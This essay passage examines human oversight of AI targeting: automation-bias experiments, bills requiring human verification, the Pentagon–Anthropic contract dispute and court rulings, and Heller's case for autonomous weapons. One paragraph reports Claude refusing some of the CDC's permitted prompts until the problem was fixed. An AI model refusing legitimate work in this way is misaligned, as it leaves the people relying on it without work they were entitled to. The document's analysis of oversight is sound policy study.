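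Deptula, who also defends autonomous weapons on ethical grounds, replies in the magazine that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents is unlikely to be useful in a war with a competitor such as China, given its pace and scale. He may be right that officers could not give every ship and missile battery the hours of study they once gave a single insurgent. But many of those targets would be warships and launchers at sea or on bases, which are easier to identify as military than a man in an apartment. A military could reserve its slowest checks for the targets where a mistake is most likely to kill civilians.

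### Approval and authentication

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) in Military Times. The hearing appears to be the one the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission announced as *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose five witnesses included Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing is better evidence of critics' fears than of how officers work.

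Authenticating a target means confirming that the building or person is what the system indicates, which takes time and usually a second source of information. An officer can approve a target without doing this, by agreeing with the screen. An officer who sees only the software's summary has nothing to compare it with, however long they look.

A bipartisan bill from July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after it became law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill sensibly exempts missile defence, where the main problem is the lack of time, not the number of targets.

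The bill would still leave open how thorough the check must be. Just Security raises the same problem with a group of Senate bills from May and June, which mostly require human review without specifying how much time, information and independence the reviewer needs. One of them, from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would require additional human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs, but this would miss wrong outputs to which the software assigns high confidence.

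Finding a non-AI source may also become harder. By September 2026 all US combatant commands used Maven. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. A single system is easier to use, but an analyst who doubts its output may have fewer independent sources to check it against.

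## Experiments on people who check machine advice

A rule that a person must approve every target is useful only if that person can catch the machine's mistakes. To measure automation bias, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow the wrong advice. They also count how often people reject correct advice, which they call algorithm aversion. If people check badly, that supports the premise that human ability is limited, but it also undermines the assurance that a person in the loop makes delegation safe.

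### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds each, with part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

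Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners. If they are right, a short course on AI could make an officer trust it more than no course would, but the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

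Changing an answer was sometimes reasonable, because the advice was often right. Participants got only about 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, little better than chance, so many of them had good reason to listen to an adviser. They changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But in those rounds they had less time and the aircraft was better hidden, so the difference doesn't show the effect of time pressure alone.

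Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials in these rounds, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers' model predicts 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

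Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The cadets did 1,180 easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. Kahn and colleagues report 516, so their total seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet whose first answer was right had no reason to change it, but would still count as rejecting correct advice.

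The comparison is encouraging about cadets but is weak evidence that training made the difference. The cadets volunteered, took the survey three years after the public did, and did much better on the practice task (77 per cent correct, against 52). The gap remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores and background in AI, so knowledge of AI is less likely to explain it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training had an effect.

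### A robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in a simulation of drone strikes. Its experiments tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 Americans online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it was. They answered, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

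The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and it disagreed with them at random in half the trials. When it disagreed, the students changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time and the online participants 67.3 per cent. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent before they heard the robot to 53.8 per cent after it disagreed with them, and the online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Participants had seen pictures of children and of the damage done by a drone strike, and most said they took the task seriously.

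Participants had no time limit, but extra time would hardly have helped because the symbol had disappeared and they could check the robot's advice only against their memory. An officer who sees only the software's summary of a target is in a similar position.

Some of this deference was reasonable. Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100, and those who deferred had been less confident than those who did not. Someone who is unsure should listen to a competent partner. But participants mistakenly assumed that the robot was competent, even though they never found out which answers were right.

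This experiment does not support removing the person. A robot that guesses is right about half the time, so it would have done worse alone than the students did alone.

### Soldiers who trusted the machine less

By contrast, two experiments found that Israeli military personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence about the target came from human officers than when it came from AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested its effect on 2,015 people, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports the difference in approval, which was larger when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage and disappeared when participants received more detailed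 information.

Shereshevsky concludes that the study found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns against reading too much into one study. It tests whether soldiers trust software more than colleagues, not whether they can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Someone can approve fewer strikes recommended by AI than by analysts and still approve too many of both. The study also can't establish how officers behaved in Gaza, where they reportedly made 20-second checks under the pressure of a real war, although Kahn and colleagues think that report was probably wrong.

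Cadets in an Australian study ignored the machine's advice almost entirely. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in charge of a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each watched 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching friendly troops, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly.

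The cadets' mistakes make that result less reassuring. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. The published estimates for the sharper footage imply that cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when it was a rifle but only about 29 per cent when it was a camera, so they usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of those errors, but the cadets don't seem to have used them. With only 81 participants, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

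### Why people defer in one study and not in another

People can follow bad advice even when they can see the evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Even for very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

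The radiologists could see the image, just as the Australian cadets could see the video. The results probably differed partly because the radiologists had just watched the system get ten cases right, whereas Dobos and colleagues had warned their cadets that labels could be wrong. Patriot crews had also learned to trust their system before it misidentified friendly aircraft. Task difficulty probably matters too, since most people are more confident that they can recognise a rifle than a tumour.

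If a good record makes people less careful, better software will make the human check worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Armies may still have reason to prefer the better software. Suppose a system gets 10 targets in 100 wrong and an alert reviewer catches six of them, which leaves four. An improved system gets only two wrong, and a complacent reviewer catches neither. The improved system leads to fewer mistaken strikes, but its reviewer contributes nothing to safety. If the software later makes more errors because conditions differ from its training data, the reviewer may not notice.

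### Time pressure and chatbots

None of the military experiments isolates the effect of a deadline, so the best evidence on time pressure comes from civilians. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people tried to solve puzzles whose obvious answer is often wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). With faulty advice, participants got only about 31 per cent of the puzzles right (PsyPost, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident, even when its advice was wrong.

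In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Shaw and Nave conclude that faulty advice lowered accuracy with or without such limits. People can therefore fail to check advice even when they have no deadline, so removing a deadline will not necessarily make them check it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, found that time pressure made participants rely more heavily on the AI's estimates, so their errors were worse when the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, and AI assistance seemed to reduce the overall damage that time pressure did to their performance. This gives some support for using machines when people are rushed, as long as the machine is usually right.

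People may also spend longer on a decision without checking the machine's advice any better. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more to lose took longer to decide, yet tended to defer more to AI that was wrong.

### From the laboratory to a war

Most of these participants were students, cadets or members of online panels. The Israeli study used military personnel, but no lives depended on their decisions. Real danger could make people more careful or make them grateful for any answer. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed senior US officers and found that they trusted AI more when it had a degree of human control and international oversight. These preferences don't show how the same officers would treat a recommendation at the end of a long shift.

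The experiments were also short and used simple material, such as drawings of aircraft or brief clips. An analyst may review thousands of recommendations over several months, most of them correct, but Horowitz and Kahn's advisers and Holbrook's robot were wrong about half the time. Errors that occur once in a hundred cases are probably harder to catch, so the experiments may overstate how well people would check a mostly reliable system.

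More importantly, the researchers decided in advance how often the advice would be right. They measured how people respond to advice, not whether a working military system identifies targets better than a person does. Someone who argues for removing the human check needs that comparison too, under the conditions in which the system would operate.

### What improves checking, and what it costs

Explanations are the most obvious remedy, but the results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This suggests that an analyst checking a target list should be shown a dated photograph of the building rather than a paragraph about how the software reached its score. In the Israeli study, more detail made soldiers as willing to approve strikes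 based on AI as strikes based on human intelligence. The researchers believe it also made the soldiers evaluate the strikes more thoughtfully. An army should still check whether the extra detail helps people find errors or only makes them comfortable approving strikes.

Another remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. According to *AI Watchdog*, measures like this reduce automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three such measures failed in a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also answered before they received any advice, and Holbrook's participants still deferred to the advice most of the time.

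*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result after a much longer collaboration. Sixty-two US military cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months, then chose how to balance soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imagined war. They recorded a choice before hearing the adviser's recommendation. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48 per cent changed their choice, and the share was almost identical for robot and human advisers. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The question had no agreed right answer, so these changes were not necessarily errors, but recording a first judgement did not stop many of the cadets from abandoning it. The record does at least let a commander see how often reviewers abandon their own view and whether they were right to.

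Forced delays and similar interruptions can help, but *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. Busy soldiers may well look for ways around them. The interruptions can also take too much time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people under time pressure responded faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's advice before deciding. Making them answer first would have slowed them down for little benefit.

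Analysts reviewing a target list can usually take an extra minute to record an independent judgement. But when a ship's crew has only seconds to decide on a missile, any improvement in how it checks machine advice has to come from earlier training and design.

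## The Pentagon and Anthropic: the 90-second missile

In 2026 the claim that people are too slow became part of a dispute over a software contract. Anthropic let the US military use its language model, Claude, for most purposes but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the use of autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, responded to the second ban by describing a series of emergencies in which no person could act fast enough.

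The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the background. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two.

### Michael's scenarios

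Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and found, as he told Pirate Wires (2026), 25 pages of things he couldn't do with Claude, including planning missile strikes. Over three months of talks, he and other officials tested Anthropic's terms against imagined attacks:

- **A hypersonic missile.** China fires a missile at more than five times the speed of sound, and the United States has 90 seconds to respond. Michael told this version on a podcast, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In the Pirate Wires interview it was a barrage.
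- **An intercontinental missile.** A defence official described a meeting at which Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. This account appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*.
- **A drone swarm.** Hundreds of drones descend on American troops, too many for people to fight off.
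- **A laser at night.** Soldiers are asleep on a base while a laser shoots down drones by itself. Michael asked who could oppose that. In one interview he combined it with the swarm.

According to Michael, Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and the swarm. He replied that "exceptions doesn't work", because he couldn't predict everything the military might do with AI over the next 20 years. He wanted permission for every lawful use, and Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to that.

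The two sides disagree over what Anthropic said about the missile. Michael says the company told him it might allow an exception but that he should call each time he needed one. In a sworn declaration, he dated this to a meeting on 4 December 2025. Anthropic calls the account "patently false" and says it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence. Michael told Pirate Wires that 20 people in the room could confirm his version. The defence official placed the conversation in January and said the weapon was an intercontinental missile, so there may have been two conversations, or one that people remember differently.

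The California district court found that the ban was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The company cannot see the military's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Requiring a crew to phone a software company during a 90-second attack would be absurd, but a crew that skipped the call could still have used Claude, and any dispute over the contract could have been handled afterwards.

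A model can still refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A refusal during a missile attack would be much worse than a delayed health report. The military can test a model for such refusals before using it, but no test covers every situation.

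### What Anthropic objected to

Anthropic's chief executive strongly supported using AI for defence in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He noted that the military already relied on Claude for intelligence analysis, and he accepted that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical. But he objected that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, and that using them this way would put both troops and civilians at risk.

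Michael and Amodei were therefore arguing about different premises. Michael's scenarios are meant to show that people cannot act in time and that doing nothing would be unacceptable. Amodei could accept both points and still deny that Claude would do the job well enough, since a shorter deadline makes a person less able to do the task without making the model any better at it.

Anthropic considers Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons but would accept it in missile defence, even though a failure there could destroy a city. This is probably because a wrong choice over an empty ocean wastes an interceptor, while one in a street kills someone. In his emails to Michael, Amodei tied his doubts about reliability to the grave consequences of a mistake, which fits this reading.

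The Pentagon can fairly ask why the seller should decide what is reliable enough. It runs its own evaluations of each new model, and it knows more than Anthropic about missiles. Amodei answered in an email of 15 January that the company knew how its models fail. Both kinds of knowledge are necessary, but the Pentagon could have used Anthropic's without letting the company make the final decision.

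### The designation and the two courts

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation.

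Anthropic challenged it in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws:

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 law on the security of federal purchases |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Main reason | The Pentagon punished Anthropic for its views and had no sound basis for fearing sabotage | Anthropic could shape later versions of Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon needs |

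In California, the judge noted that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here". The message was odd because Michael had just described the company as an unacceptable threat. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to models already in use.

The D.C. Circuit considered future versions of Claude, each of which Anthropic trains. The majority held that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It read the 2018 law as applying regardless of the company's good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits that the government dislikes. The majority had "no quarrel" with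 the California decision, because the law in that case is narrower.

The courts also disagreed about urgency. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the need to move quickly justified this, but the California judge found no urgency that would justify it. Her view fits better with the Pentagon's plan, which left Claude in its systems for up to six months during a war with Iran.

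The later ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Officials had already planned to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. As of December 2026, the designation under the 2018 law is still in force.

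Both courts ruled on what the government may do to a supplier that refuses a contract term. Neither decided whether software should be allowed to fire without a person, so neither decision settles the argument over delegation.

### From one missile to every lawful use

All four scenarios involve shooting at objects. The attacker sets the deadline, and Americans may die if the military holds fire. Automatic missile defence is easiest to justify under roughly these conditions, and few people in this debate would insist that an officer approve each shot at a hundred incoming drones.

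The permission Michael wanted was much broader:

| Use | Who sets the deadline? | What does the weapon attack? | Do the scenarios support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a hypersonic missile | The enemy | A missile | Yes |
| Shooting down a swarm over a base | The enemy | Drones | Yes |
| Searching a city for enemy fighters | Usually the attacking army | People | No |
| Striking a list of suspects at home | The attacking army | People | No |

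Each of these four uses could be carried out lawfully, so "all lawful uses" could cover them all. The time limit supports only the first two. If the military cites the missile to get permission for all four, it is using a strong case to justify much weaker ones.

Michael had a reasonable case for a general rule. The Pentagon employs about three million people, and its officials can't list in advance every situation in which one of them might need AI. A list of permitted uses would leave out something important, and the military would then depend on a company's goodwill, perhaps in the middle of a war. Michael also pointed out that safety tests, internal policies and regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration already restrict "lawful" use.

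However, one exception can cover many scenarios. Anthropic could have allowed Claude in any system that attacks only incoming missiles and unmanned aircraft, which would have covered everything on Michael's list and defensive uses nobody has thought of yet. The uses left out would mostly be those in which a weapon chooses people to kill, which none of the four scenarios involves.

Some cases would fall near the edge of such a category. The best way to stop a missile may be to destroy its launcher before it fires, but a launcher has a crew, as a fighter jet carrying missiles has a pilot. Someone would have to decide whether the exception covers such targets, and Michael would not want that person to work for Anthropic. But these cases are difficult because people would die, which is a reason to argue for them separately.

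The scenarios also conflate two deadlines. The crew has 90 seconds to stop the missile, but the Pentagon has years to choose the software for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield that would put some of its weapons in space. If engineers want to use Claude in it, officials can negotiate an exception while the system is being designed and tested, before any missile is launched.

A long negotiation still has drawbacks, especially if a company changes its mind after the military has built a system around its product. Michael said he needed a partner who wouldn't "wig out in the middle". The military could protect itself by signing a contract that fixes the permitted uses for the life of the system, or by keeping a second supplier ready.

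Part of Michael's case doesn't depend on speed. He believes that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how its armed forces fight. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) also concludes from the released correspondence that the fight was over who decides. Someone could accept Michael's principle and still think the government should forbid weapons that choose people, or reject it and still let missile defences fire automatically. The 90-second missile is of very little help in deciding which contractor terms a government should accept. The government could always buy from someone else, as Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration on AI, proposed when he said the solution was to cancel the contract.

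### Whether a language model belongs in the interception

Michael told Pirate Wires that AI might help Golden Dome by distinguishing a warhead from a decoy or the missile's empty body, and by choosing a weapon to suit the trajectory. He said elsewhere that a person might not be able to make out the target by eye.

These are real problems for software, but a general language model is an unlikely choice for solving them. At five times the speed of sound, a missile travels about 1.6 kilometres per second, or 144 kilometres in 90 seconds. If the sensors take 15 seconds to establish a track and the interceptor needs 45 seconds to reach the missile, 30 seconds remain. If a language model spends ten of those seconds working through the problem, the missile flies another 16 kilometres, and the model's answer may be out of date.

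A smaller program trained on radar and infrared measurements could classify the object many times a second. Engineers could test it on millions of simulated missiles and decoys and count its mistakes. A language model is harder to test for one narrow job because it accepts almost any input and can produce almost any text. Existing missile defences track and classify targets without a language model.

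Claude could be more useful before the attack, when people would have days or months to check its work. It might help engineers write the interception software, generate test cases or summarise intelligence about a new missile. A future model might also coordinate several defences at once, if it became fast and dependable enough. Michael may have meant AI in general, in which case his example supports automatic missile defence but has little to do with Claude.

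The 30 seconds in this example may also be enough for an officer to approve or stop one launch after specialised software has sorted warheads from decoys, which a person couldn't do in that time. The case for automatic fire is stronger against a barrage than against a single missile, although one decision could cover the whole barrage, as with a drone swarm.

The intercontinental missile gives people more time, since it takes about half an hour to reach the United States. The government must decide both whether to intercept it and whether to retaliate. A senior defence official told the reporters who described the scenario that the Pentagon still requires a human in the loop for every decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon therefore applies the argument from time only to the interception.

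### When rivals get faster

Michael also defended autonomy on the grounds that rivals such as China could give it to their own drones and other machines. If they do, a military that waits for human approval may lose. This argument is partly about what rivals could do, so the case for following them depends on evidence of what they have fielded.

When both sides reason this way, they enter a race in which each side's automation leaves the other less time. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, two German arms control scholars, warn about this race.

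Suppose two armies face each other across a border, and a missile takes 30 seconds to reach the other side. Each army can see the other preparing to fire, and the attacker's officers take 60 seconds to approve the attack once the preparations are visible. The defender then has 90 seconds between the first sign of an attack and the first explosion, which is enough time because its own officers need 60 seconds to respond.

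Now one army automates its approval and cuts it to five seconds. The other has only 35 seconds of warning, too little for its officers to act, so it automates as well. Both armies now have 35 seconds, 30 of which come from the missile's flight. They have removed 55 seconds of warning by automating. Neither has gained an advantage, and either could start a war over a false alarm that someone would have caught in 90 seconds.

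The usual reply is that restraint by one side doesn't slow the other, which is correct in this example. If the second army keeps its officers in charge, they still have only 35 seconds and need 60. Its restraint would help only if the first army showed the same restraint, and the second army may have no way to tell whether it has. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily see whether a person or a program approves the launch, and a government could change that overnight.

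This reply justifies less automation than its supporters often want. The second army has a good reason to automate its interceptors, because it needs to stop a fast attack. Automated interceptors don't shorten the first army's warning of an attack, though a very effective defense could make that army fear for its ability to retaliate. But automating the second army's own attacks leaves the first army less time to respond, which gives it a reason to go even faster. An army may also be able to gain time by moving its forces back from the border, or protect them well enough to survive a first strike and respond later.

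The point about one-sided restraint also applies to companies. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its competitors accepted them, so its restraint hardly slowed the military down. Hegseth himself told Amodei that he had many other vendors. But if other companies can supply what the military needs, it is harder to argue that Anthropic's refusal left the country exposed to missiles. The main danger was the months needed to replace Claude, which was already deeply embedded in classified systems.

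### The rules the Pentagon already had

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The version in force when the dispute began dates from January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It requires realistic testing, and most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Whoever holds Michael's post is one of the three officials who give the first approval.

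The directive has an exception that closely matches his scenarios. A weapon does not need the special review if an operator supervises it and it attacks only objects. It must also be defending a crewed base or vehicle from an attack too fast or too large for people to handle. A laser that shoots down drones over a sleeping base would qualify if someone was awake to supervise it. Interceptors in orbit probably wouldn't, because they aren't defending one place, but the Pentagon could still approve them after a review.

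The Pentagon had already written a general rule with an exception for lack of time, without listing every future attack. This makes Michael's complaint about exceptions less convincing. He could reply that the Pentagon interprets the exception under the directive, whereas a company did so under Anthropic's terms. This difference is serious, but it is again about authority.

The word "lawful" also mattered so much because the directive is a policy, and a defence secretary can revise or waive parts of it without asking Congress. If a future secretary removed the reviews, a contract for "all lawful uses" would allow whatever the law still permitted, whereas Anthropic's ban would have stayed in place. For the same reason, officials' assurances about current plans could not settle the dispute. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in February that it had no interest in deploying autonomous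 weapons, and about a week later Michael said it needed a partner to work on them.

Congress could set limits that bind the Pentagon whichever company it buys from. Some lawmakers have called for this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Most of the Senate bills of May and June 2026 require human review, but a review by an officer with ten seconds to decide might satisfy them. The July bill on verifying AI-generated targets handles Michael's kind of emergency better, because it exempts missile defence but keeps the rule for slower attacks.

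Meanwhile, the Pentagon is organising for more autonomy with a planned Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring its drone efforts together. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo calls for the command to start operating by 1 October 2027. That gives officials about ten months to decide which weapons may fire without approval and at which targets.

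## Kevin Jon Heller's case against relying on human judgment, and his critics

Michael's 90-second missile is an argument from lack of time. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who teaches at the University of Copenhagen and advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, starts instead from how badly people judge in combat. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), reasons roughly like this:

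1. Critics say that machines lack the understanding and compassion they would need to obey the law of war.
2. These critics implicitly compare machines with an ideal soldier, who sees accurately, thinks rationally, controls his fear and anger, and does what he means to do.
3. Real soldiers suffer from bias, fear, fatigue and physical limits.
4. Most of the law depends on things that a machine could learn to recognise.
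5. Sensors and AI keep improving, while soldiers' judgement is very hard to improve.
6. Autonomous weapons will therefore come to obey the law better than soldiers do.

Two replies appeared in 2025, and Heller answered them. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he says a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular situation only if it shows that the weapon would obey the law there at least as well as soldiers would. He expects weapons to meet this standard first in the air and at sea. He now says that meeting it in dense cities may take decades or never happen, although in 2023 he predicted that accuracy would eventually give machines a significant advantage in close urban combat.

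### What the law asks a machine to recognise

Human Rights Watch argues that telling civilians from fighters can require reading people's intentions, which machines can't do. Heller replies that the law mostly depends on what is visible. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he intends, and one who wants to surrender gains protection only when he shows it, for example by raising his hands or waving a white flag.

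Heller accepts that some cases are harder. Human Rights Watch imagines a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller agrees that a person could understand this scene better than a machine if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing that reveals the game. But he then changes the example so that the soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die, the children are fifteen-year-old boys, and fighting is raging around the soldier. Heller argues that this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake.

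That is probably true, but the new details also make the machine's task harder. The noise that distracts the soldier could keep a microphone from picking up the mother's voice, and a fifteen-year-old with a realistic rifle looks more like a fighter to software too.

Proportionality requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which is harder to reduce to recognition. Heller concedes that machines will struggle with this in some settings, but doubts that soldiers do it well. He also expects precise weapons to make the problem easier because they hit fewer bystanders. But precision helps only if the weapon is aimed at the right target. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and greater precision would not have prevented those deaths.

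### Tired, frightened and biased soldiers

The longest part of Heller's article collects research on how people decide under pressure. These are some of the most relevant findings he cites:

| Who took part | What researchers found | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| US military cadets looking at men with guns or tools | They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing | Stereotypes affect whether people see a weapon |
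| Students holding a gun or a ball | Those with the gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands | Being armed can distort perception |
| Patriot operators judging aircraft | Misleading information led to more errors when it came early | People hold on to first impressions |
| Officers in a shipboard air-defence unit | They gave more weight to evidence for their own conclusions, and experience made almost no difference | Experience doesn't remove bias |
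| Norwegian cadets after extreme sleep loss | 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they couldn't identify as combatants | Exhausted soldiers may obey unlawful orders |
| Experienced infantry in a state of high anxiety | Their shooting accuracy fell by 20 to 40 per cent | Fear makes soldiers miss |
| Anxious police officers facing armed or surrendering suspects | Wrong decisions almost doubled, to nearly 20 per cent | Fear makes people shoot when they shouldn't |

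This is good evidence that real soldiers fall well short of the ideal. But Heller doesn't report how any machine scored on these tests, so the results don't show that a machine would do better. The Norwegian result is especially awkward for his case, because an autonomous weapon would also obey that order unless someone had programmed it to refuse.

The findings also point to different remedies. Guided ammunition can correct a frightened soldier's aim while the soldier still picks the target. A display can show all the evidence about an aircraft at once instead of letting the first report dominate.

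Heller is pessimistic about correcting bias. He cites US and Canadian military reviews which found that teaching people about their biases, or telling them to consider the opposite view, does little for fast and complex decisions. He sees promise in reducing the influence of emotion by changing the setting in which people choose, as when a cafeteria puts healthy food first, but he rejects this for war because armies don't choose the situations their soldiers meet in combat. Armies do, however, choose what appears on a screen, how long a shift lasts and who may authorise a strike.

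Heller also discusses real strikes. In 2015 US forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan that they had mistaken for a Taliban base. They thought its arches confirmed this because a nearby Taliban base had similar ones, but such arches were common in the region. In 2021 a US drone strike on a car in Afghanistan killed ten civilians. The military had expected an attack from a car of the same make and model, and the operators overlooked signs that this was a different one.

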